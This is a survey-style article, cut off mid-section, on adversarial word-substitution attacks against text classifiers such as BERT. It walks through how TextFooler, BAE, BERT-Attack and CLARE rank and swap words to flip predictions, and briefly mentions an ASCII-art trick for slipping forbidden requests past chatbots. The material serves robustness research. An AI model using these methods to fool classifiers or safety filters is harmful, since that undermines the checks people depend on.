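# Do adversarial attacks on language models survive when meaning and grammar must be preserved?

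## What is an adversarial example in text, and what makes one valid?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer should stay the same. In text, the alteration is usually a change of words. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. With "Spotless" in place of "Perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence. The model under attack is called the victim model. Here it was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to particular tasks.

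An adversarial example shows a model error only if the change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. This is almost guaranteed for images but not for text, and most disagreement about attacks on text starts with whether the correct answer has changed.

### From images to words

The term comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

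$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found a change that a viewer could hardly see. They assumed that such a small change cannot turn a picture of one object into a picture of another.

That assumption is very safe for images. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than that. Classifiers do respond, and a linear model shows why. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of $n$ values moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$,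 the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. When $n$ is large, the output can change a lot even though the change to each pixel is invisible. In the best-known demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

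Elsayed and colleagues also define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is visible. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) collects several definitions, some of which require a small or imperceptible change, while others require only malicious design. In images, though, the small size of the change was also the evidence that the panda was still a panda, so no human judge had to confirm it.

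Text offers no such evidence, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a reader can generally see a change of even one word or character. Text also has no standard measure of distance equivalent to $\|r\|$ for pixels. Counting edits is a poor substitute, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, as in their example of "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial". A large visible change can also leave the meaning intact. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, so the prompt looks completely different but the request is the same.

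### The formal condition

If a change to text cannot be invisible, a successful attack must be defined another way. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, propose a two-part definition. Let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ an input that it gets right. An altered text $x_{adv}$ is a successful adversarial example if it meets the attacker's goal, written $G(F, x_{adv})$, and satisfies every constraint $C_i(x, x_{adv})$. The goal is usually to change the prediction, so that $F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x)$, but it can also be to produce a particular wrong label or, against a translation system, to change every word of the output.

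This condition does not include the true label of $x_{adv}$. Attacks on classifiers instead assume that the altered text has the same true label as the original, as *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explicitly states. The constraints are meant to make this assumption reasonable, but the attack still counts as a success when they fail to do so.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, usually only those the model got right before the attack, for which the attack finds an adversarial example. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until the model makes a mistake. On Yelp reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT would get 970 right before the attack and 66 after it. The attack would therefore succeed on 904 of the 970, a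 success rate of 93.2%.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four groups and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | An altered line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
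| Grammaticality | The change introduces no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last line keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but nobody who knows the sonnet would believe it.

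Not every attack needs to satisfy all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may know that the uploader has altered it and not care. Among published attacks, synonym substitution aims to satisfy all four constraints, attacks that misspell words give up grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences give up overlap.

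The meaning of "valid" varies in the same way. Morris and colleagues call an example valid if it satisfies the constraints in force. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call an example valid if a human would still judge the stated answer correct. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use the word in much the same way, for texts to which people give the original label, and they measure naturalness and preserved meaning separately. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, count an attack as valid only if human judges agree that each word change keeps the meaning. An altered review can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so a percentage of "valid" examples means little unless the reader knows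 which test was used.

### Same meaning, same label

People most often confuse two properties, meaning preservation and label preservation. Meaning preservation requires the altered text to mean the same as the original, while label preservation requires only that the correct answer stay the same. Attacks mostly enforce meaning preservation in order to preserve the label, since texts with the same meaning should have the same correct answer.

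A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. Suppose the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore". The two words are synonyms, so the passage may well mean the same thing, but the correct label has changed because "wherefore" belongs to the older language. A classifier that switches its answer here is therefore correct.

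The opposite case, where an edit changes the meaning but not the correct label, is much more common. Changing "actor" to "actress" in the review "The lead actor was superb" makes the sentence about a different person. The review is still positive, and a sentiment classifier that called it negative would be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds tests on this principle. One test takes a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba and replaces "Cuba" with "Canada". This changes the request but not the sentiment, so the prediction should not change.

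Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues also test models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only the second question reverses the correct answer, even though the same kind of swap is harmless for sentiment. In translation, preserving the label nearly requires preserving the meaning, since almost any change in the source's meaning should change the output. That is why Michel and colleagues require an attack on a translation system to preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side.

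Jia and Liang attack reading-comprehension models by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph. The sentence changes the paragraph's meaning but not the correct answer to the question the model is asked. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence gives a quarterback called Jeff Dean a jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The correct answer is still Elway, but the model switched to Dean. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that the model treats two different things as the same. Synonym attacks look for oversensitivity, where the model treats two equivalent texts as different. A strict semantics constraint would exclude the Jeff Dean example, even though the model's answer is clearly wrong.

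### How an attack works

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library, on the observation that attacks on language models can be split into four parts. The goal function determines whether the model's output counts as a success. The transformation generates possible changes, such as substitutes from a thesaurus or a list of nearby words. The constraints rule out some of these changes. The search method sets which changes to try and in what order. The library rebuilds 16 published attacks this way, and many of them share most of their parts.

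One example starts with the negative review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which a BERT classifier trained on film reviews labelled correctly. The attack, a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, was meant to make the classifier give any wrong label.

1. The search method deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Words with a large effect come first. It leaves function words such as "the" alone.
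2. For the word it has reached, say "film", the transformation lists the nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. "Films" is one of them.
3. The constraints test each candidate: whether it is close enough to the old word, whether it is the same part of speech, whether the whole sentence is still close enough to the original, and whether a grammar checker finds new errors.
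4. The search queries the victim model with the survivors. If any of them changes the label, the attack picks the one closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitution that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Here one substitution was enough. BERT labelled "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" positive.

This example is grammatical, differs from the original by one letter, and would lead few readers to suspect a machine. A strict reader could dispute its validity as a paraphrase, because the writer now advises against more than one film. But advice to skip the films is no more favourable than advice to skip the film, so the correct label stays the same and there is little doubt that the model made a mistake.

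An attack's success rate depends on the parts of the attack as well as on the model. Yoo and colleagues define an attack's search space as all the texts that the transformation can produce and that pass every constraint. Looser constraints enlarge this space and make it more likely to contain a text that fools the model. They ran the same greedy search against BERT on Yelp reviews in three search spaces. It succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with neighbours from word vectors, 63.2% with synonyms from WordNet, and 93.2% with substitutes from HowNet; the last two sources are hand-built lexical databases. When they kept the word-vector space and varied the search method instead, success ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%. A new attack that reports a higher success rate than its predecessor may simply have accepted worse substitutes.

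### What the success rates are evidence of

Researchers agree that the attacks change models' predictions, but disagree about whether this shows a flaw in the models. Jin and colleagues read the collapse in accuracy as a weakness of the models, because a reader would still classify the altered texts correctly. On this view, the errors bear on both security and how well the models have learned their task. Hauser and colleagues ask whether the attacks are "just introducing nonsense". They estimate that at least 96% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve the original meaning, and a model's error on bad input does not by itself show a defect.

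Examples from a single attack, TextFooler, support both readings. It produced "Spotless performance by the actor". It also changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative both times. The success rate counts both as successes, although many readers would also judge the second phrase negative.

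The argument continues with newer models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the old definition to large language models, requiring that the altered sentence keep the original meaning and that the model misclassify it. Researchers also still publish attacks on BERT, and the evaluation in *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o, a large language model, to check whether an attack works only because it changed the meaning.

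If requiring validity removes most successes, valid attacks might be called infeasible. (NIST uses the word for altered inputs that break the rules of their domain, such as impossible network traffic.) Calling attacks infeasible can mean three things, which need very different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that no valid example exists, meaning that no text that keeps the original's meaning or label makes the model err. A failed attack cannot establish this, because it tries only a small fraction of the possible texts. Yoo and colleagues note that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, which is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ for a 20-word review with ten substitutes per word. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times per film review, and those reviews average 20 words. A single valid example refutes the claim for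 a given input and model, and anyone who accepts "Skip the films" as valid has one.

**Valid examples may also exist but be rare**. This could mean that few inputs have any, or that an input has some but they make up a tiny share of its possible rewordings. Adversarial images illustrate the second case. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as lying in "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, yet they found one near every image they tried. This kind of rarity protects a model against accidents but does little against an attacker with a good search method.

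Finally, the claim may be only that **known searches do not find valid adversarial examples**. Morris and colleagues reach this kind of conclusion, writing that with meaning and grammar enforced, models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks". Better searches or other ways of rewording a text might still succeed. A low success rate directly supports only this version of the claim, because any success rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs that have an adversarial example somewhere in the attack's search space. It is a lower bound on the share with a valid one only if the constraints exclude every invalid example.

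## How do attacks check meaning and grammar automatically?

An attack tries too many rewordings for people to check each one. Jin and colleagues report that on long film reviews from IMDB, TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per review. Attacks therefore use automatic constraints based on distances between word vectors, distances between sentence vectors, part-of-speech tags, and sometimes a grammar checker or a language model. Most of these return a score, so the attack's designer has to choose a cut-off. The cut-offs vary widely between attacks, and the code sometimes uses a different cut-off from the one in the paper.

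### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn. If $F_Y$ is the victim model's confidence in the correct label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text $X$ without the word $w_i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler scores the word by adding the fall in confidence in the old label to the rise in confidence in the new one. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 95% confident that a review is positive, but only 40% confident after "great" is deleted. Confidence in "positive" falls by 0.55 and confidence in "negative" rises by 0.55, so "great" scores 1.10.

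The attack skips function words because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Ranking the remaining words makes the attack much more effective. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 11.5% when Jin and colleagues used the ranking to choose which words to replace, compared with 68.3% when they chose the same share of words at random.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours among the adjusted word vectors, called counter-fitted embeddings. The adjustment is needed because ordinary word vectors are based on the contexts in which words appear, so they place "good" close to "bad", which appears in similar contexts. TextFooler then checks each neighbour's word similarity and part of speech. Finally, it compares the sentences before and after the change using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a Google model that turns a sentence into a single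 vector.

TextFooler tests the remaining candidates on the victim model. If none of them changes the label or lowers the model's confidence, TextFooler keeps the original word and moves to the next one. The attack fails if TextFooler has tried every word without changing the label.

The sentence check does remove some bad substitutes. In "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. Removing the check also made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy under attack on the short reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%.

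The code that Jin and colleagues released applies looser checks than their paper describes. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the developers of TextAttack analysed the code and found that it uses 0.5. Their reconstruction also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This would allow one of the errors the paper lists, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

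### Cosine similarity and the 0.841 threshold

Word and sentence checks usually compare vectors by the angle $\theta$ between them. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For example, the vectors $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ have a dot product of $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. Vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths, and vectors at right angles score 0. Word and sentence vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

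Some attacks measure the distance between word vectors instead. Morris and colleagues show that distance and cosine similarity are interchangeable for vectors of length 1, because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$. GeneticAttack, a synonym attack from 2018, requires a word cosine of at least 0.75, which is equivalent to a squared distance of at most 0.5. TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5 allows a squared distance of up to 1. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter when it applies to squared distance than when it applies to cosine.

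TextFooler's sentence threshold, which people usually quote as 0.841, is on yet another scale. Angular similarity is $1 - \theta/\pi$, with the angle in radians, and runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to 0 for opposite ones. The odd number comes from a bug. According to TextAttack, the original code forgets to divide by $\pi$ and simply requires $1 - \theta \geq 0.5$. A sentence therefore passes if its vector has turned by at most 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. Converting that angle to the two standard scales gives

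$$1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} = 0.841 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(0.5) = 0.878$$

so an angular similarity of 0.841 and a cosine of 0.878 are the same rule. The bug made the check much stricter. With the division by $\pi$ in place, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted any angle up to 90 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.

BAE, a later attack built on TextFooler's code, inherited the problem, and its name covers three different sentence checks. The BAE paper (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives a minimum cosine of 0.8, which allows an angle of 37 degrees. TextAttack converts this threshold to $1 - 0.2/\pi = 0.936$, on the assumption that BAE's code has the same bug. As an angular similarity, 0.936 allows 11 degrees, but the library applies it as a plain cosine, which allows 21 degrees.

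### Which text the encoder compares

Replacing one word in a 200-word review hardly changes the encoder's vector for the whole text. Chiang and Lee (2022) explain in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that TextFooler and BAE therefore give the encoder only a 15-word window, made up of the replaced word and seven words on each side.

Texts shorter than the window get little or no checking. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check for them. The BAE team told TextAttack's developers that it had lowered the threshold to 0.1 for short inputs, which "translates roughly to almost always accepting the new text".

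This matters most for SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences that TextFooler edits there average 8 words, so the check would rarely run. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they removed the check on SNLI, BERT's accuracy under attack fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity of the altered sentences fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. They attribute this to the encoder being less sensitive to changes in short sentences, which may also contribute.

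TextFooler also compares each new window with the text just before that substitution, so small permitted changes can add up. In the worst case, three substitutions that each pass the check could each turn the vector by 28.6 degrees in the same direction, leaving it 86 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.07. BAE originally made the same comparison, but its developers suggested comparing with the original text instead, and TextAttack's version of BAE does so.

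### Other sources of replacements

PWWS, an attack from 2019, replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense. It decides which words to replace first by combining how much the model relies on each word with the effect of that word's best synonym. It has no further check on meaning or grammar, and it pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses, so a replacement may not fit the sense used in the sentence. Chiang and Lee give the example of "I highly recommend it". In that sentence, "recommend" has the synonym "commend", but PWWS can also use "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

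WordNet and word vectors give the same replacements for a word in every sentence. Several attacks from 2020 instead use masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from their context. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "The restaurant service was poor", word vectors may suggest "broke" for "poor", while a model that uses the whole sentence may suggest "terrible".

But a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. BAE hides the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers as candidates. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", "bad" fits just as well, so BAE depends on the sentence encoder to reject it. BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones.

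BERT-Attack tries to avoid this problem by leaving the original word visible to BERT. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is hidden, "dog" is an equally fluent answer, but leaving "cat" visible steers the predictions towards related words. This also takes less computation, since one run of BERT produces candidates for every position. Because BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

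BERT-Attack needs a lot of computation for rare words, because BERT splits them into pieces and the attack considers every combination of candidates for the pieces. With 48 candidates per piece, a word in three pieces has $48^3 = 110{,}592$ combinations. TextAttack now uses 8 candidates by default to save time, which reduces this to 512, so its version of BERT-Attack searches a much smaller space than the one in the paper.

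CLARE allows more kinds of edit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, let it replace a word, insert one, or merge two words into one, so a text of $n$ words has $3n$ possible actions. For each action it puts a mask in the text, giving $\tilde{x}$, and considers the candidates

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \;\; \text{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}$$

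Here $p_{\text{MLM}}$ is the probability that the masked language model gives to the word $z$, and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ filled in. The first condition is meant to keep the text fluent, and the second to preserve its meaning. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's values as $k = 0.005$ and $\ell = 0.7$. Higher values would produce better text but fewer successful attacks, and CLARE's designers chose these as a compromise. Some permitted edits change the content by design. One of their example insertions turns "I recommend" into "I highly recommend", and a merge can shorten "New York" to "York".

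The remaining two attacks again use counter-fitted neighbours. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts, combines and mutates the most promising ones, and uses a language model to screen the candidates. Its search is thorough but slow. When Morris and colleagues ran this search against BERT under TextFooler's constraints, it succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and needed about 3,226 queries per review, while TextFooler's own search succeeded on 91.1% and needed 77.

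By contrast, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents A2T as a fast way to produce examples for training. A2T ranks words by the gradient, which shows how sensitive the model's error is to each word, so it doesn't have to delete each word and query the model again. For the sentence check, it replaces USE with a small version of BERT trained to rate sentence similarity.

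The table lists the settings in TextAttack where the library's version differs from the paper. For BERT-Attack it gives the paper's 48 candidates.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Checks and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Word cosine at least 0.5; same part of speech, or noun for verb; USE cosine at least 0.878 on a 15-word window, against the current text |
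| GeneticAttack | Counter-fitted neighbours | Word cosine at least 0.75; language-model score; limit on the share of words changed |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT predictions, word visible | USE cosine at least 0.2 on the whole text, against the original; at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE (replacement only) | 50 BERT predictions, word hidden | Same part of speech, or noun for verb; USE cosine at least 0.936 on a 15-word window, against the original |
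| CLARE | Up to 50 predictions per action from a small RoBERTa, a relative of BERT | Minimum model probability of 0.0005 to replace and 0.005 to merge, none to insert; USE cosine at least 0.7 on a 15-word window, against the original |
| A2T | Counter-fitted neighbours, or BERT predictions in a variant | Word-vector similarity; same part of speech; sentence cosine from a small BERT; limit on the share of words changed |

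The thresholds for sentence similarity alone range from 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees between the sentence vectors, to 0.936. BERT-Attack and BAE are similar apart from their thresholds, but when Hauser and colleagues ran the TextAttack versions on short Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded on 93% and BAE on 32%. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly.

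### What the meaning checks measure

A word-vector check scores a pair of words without their context, so "poor" and "broke" get the same score in a sentence about a restaurant as in one about a bankrupt person. A sentence encoder takes context into account but compresses the whole sentence into a single vector. Researchers test such encoders on the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Morris and colleagues cite correlations of 0.782 with these ratings for USE and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained on the task. Correlations this high are enough to rank sentence pairs roughly, but they don't establish what score shows that a particular edit has kept the meaning.

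BERTScore, which none of the seven attacks uses as a constraint, keeps a separate vector for each word or word piece (a token), computed in context. It matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the results. If the original has tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the altered text has $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_m$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

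$R$ falls when something in the original has no counterpart in the new text, and $P$ falls when the new text contains something extra. A paraphrase can score well even if it shares few words with the original. But a small edit barely changes the averages. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the replaced one has a best match of 0.6, $R$ and $P$ are both 0.98. A loose synonym and a word that reverses the verdict would get the same score if each had a best match of 0.6.

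### Grammar and fluency

Part-of-speech matching is the simplest grammar check. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack rejects candidates whose label differs from the original word's. This stops an adjective from replacing a noun, but it allows a verb in the wrong form. Morris and colleagues found "i can't compares friday after next to them" among the altered texts. The check also doesn't test whether the new word keeps the meaning. In another of Jin and colleagues' errors, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

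LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, is better suited to such errors. It applies thousands of hand-written rules for English, including one that requires the base form of a verb after "can't". It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to check words that people often confuse. An attack can count the errors before and after a change and reject the change if the count rises. None of the seven attacks does this, although Morris and colleagues added it to their stricter version of TextFooler. The tool depends on properly formatted text, and one popular set of film reviews is hard to parse because it is all in lower case with the punctuation split off. A grammar checker also would not flag "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", because the sentence is grammatical even though its meaning has changed.

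Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Odd word choices and broken syntax raise it, but so does a rare word in a grammatical sentence. A fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original can have low perplexity.

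In an experiment with CLARE's competitors, lowering perplexity barely reduced grammatical errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a filter to TextFooler that used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reject candidates that did not fit the context. On Yelp, the average perplexity of the successful examples fell from 163.3 to 90.0, against 51.5 for the original reviews, and the success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%. But LanguageTool found almost as many new grammatical errors per example, 1.21 compared with 1.23 before. BERT-Attack, with about the same perplexity (90.8), added only 0.27 errors per example. Taking the candidates from a masked language model seems to have improved grammar more than filtering word-vector neighbours by perplexity.

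### Checking every step or only the result

An attack can apply its constraints during the search or after it. In TextAttack, the search method receives only candidates that have already passed every constraint. According to correspondence quoted in TextAttack, BERT-Attack generated all its adversarial examples first and then removed those with low USE scores for sentence similarity. The cut-off was between 0.4 and 0.7 for data such as IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for data such as MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. TextAttack applies a fixed cut-off of 0.2 throughout the search.

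The same threshold can give different success rates depending on whether similarity is checked at every step or only after the attack finishes. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and two substitutions would both fool the model, one with a similarity of 0.6 and the other with 0.9. An attack that stops at the first success may find the 0.6 substitution, which the filter then removes, so the attempt counts as a failure. An attack that checks at every step rejects the 0.6 substitution and goes on to find the 0.9 one. Filtering afterwards therefore tends to understate how many inputs have an adversarial example that passes the check.

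Checking at every step adds computation because the attack must run the encoder on every candidate. It also steers the search toward texts that both pass the check and fool the victim model. If the encoder gives high similarity scores to some texts whose meaning has changed, a thorough search is likely to find them. A high score is then weaker evidence of preserved meaning than the same score for two sentences that weren't selected to pass the check.

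### Comparing the loss on both sides

Michel and colleagues avoid a fixed similarity threshold altogether for translation. They measure how much meaning the attack removes from the source sentence and how much the translation loses as a result. Let $x$ be the source, $\hat{x}$ the altered source, $y$ a correct reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the system's translations before and after the attack. With similarity scores $s$ between 0 and 1, the relative loss in the translation is

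$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

and the attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x})$$

Suppose the system's translation scores 0.60 before the attack and 0.30 after it, a relative loss of 0.5. If the altered source has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the source has lost only 0.2 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is 0.4, the source has lost 0.6, more than the translation, and the attack fails. A bad translation therefore doesn't count against the system when the attack has turned the source into nonsense.

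The criterion requires a similarity score for both the source and the target. Michel and colleagues recommend chrF, which counts the short character sequences that two texts share. It takes little compute and works across many languages, but Morris and colleagues point out that such overlap measures agree with human judgement less than sentence encoders do. A one-word edit that reverses the meaning of a long sentence leaves most of its characters in place, so chrF can record a small loss of meaning in the source when the real loss is large.

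The criterion also doesn't carry over to classifiers, because a label, unlike a translation, can't be partly wrong. If a changed label counts as a total loss, $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is 1 and any source similarity above 0 is enough for success. An attack on a classifier therefore still needs a fixed threshold for meaning, which can be checked only against human judgements.

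## Do people agree that the published attacks preserve meaning?

People mostly do not agree that the published attacks preserve meaning, although they usually give an altered text the same label as the original. The difference between these two judgments is largest for TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave the correct sentiment to 85.9% of the reviews it had altered, nearly the same share as for untouched reviews. Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning. Both figures can be right, because the two studies measured different things on different texts.

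### The developers' own tests

People who build attacks often run a small human evaluation and usually report good results. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 film reviews that GeneticAttack had altered, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint, though Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference.

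Jin and colleagues had people judge TextFooler's changes to 100 short film reviews and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI, with two native English speakers on each task. The judges' labels for the altered and original texts agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs. They rated the grammar of the altered texts only about 0.2 points lower than that of the originals on a five-point scale.

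TextFooler did worse when other teams tested it, usually to compare it with an attack of their own. Garg and Ramakrishnan gave three annotators a shuffled mix of original and altered reviews from three datasets. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested it on IMDB and QQP, a set of question pairs used for spotting duplicates. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared TextFooler with CLARE on 300 items from AG News, a dataset for sorting news into four topics. All three teams also had people label unaltered texts, which gives a needed baseline because people don't always agree with a dataset's official labels.

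| Test | Texts | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Three sets of reviews | 90.3% to 95.7% | 79.1% to 83.1% |
| *AdvExpander* | IMDB film reviews | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| *AdvExpander* | QQP question pairs | 85.0% | 71.5% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | AG News | 71% | 70.1% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short reviews | 88.8% | 85.9% |

The excellent result on news does not show that the texts kept their meaning. In one of them, TextFooler turned a network that "the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" into one that "the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television". The sentence no longer makes sense, but readers can still tell that it is about technology or business. The baseline is low because those two categories overlap, and people often choose the other one even for the original.

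Attacks damage meaning much more in sentence-pair tasks. When Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack with three judges, the judges' accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB but from 90% to 70% on MNLI. They point out that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing those words makes the relation between the sentences hard to judge. The change can also make the official label wrong. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running, which supports "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running."

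Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) present an attack called PSO in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Their "validity rate" measures only how often at least two of three workers gave an altered review its original sentiment label.

These tests were also small. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three had no human evaluation, and eight used six or fewer evaluators.

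### Asking directly about meaning

Morris and colleagues ran the first of three larger studies by people who were not promoting an attack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and recruited workers to judge them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each example, ten workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

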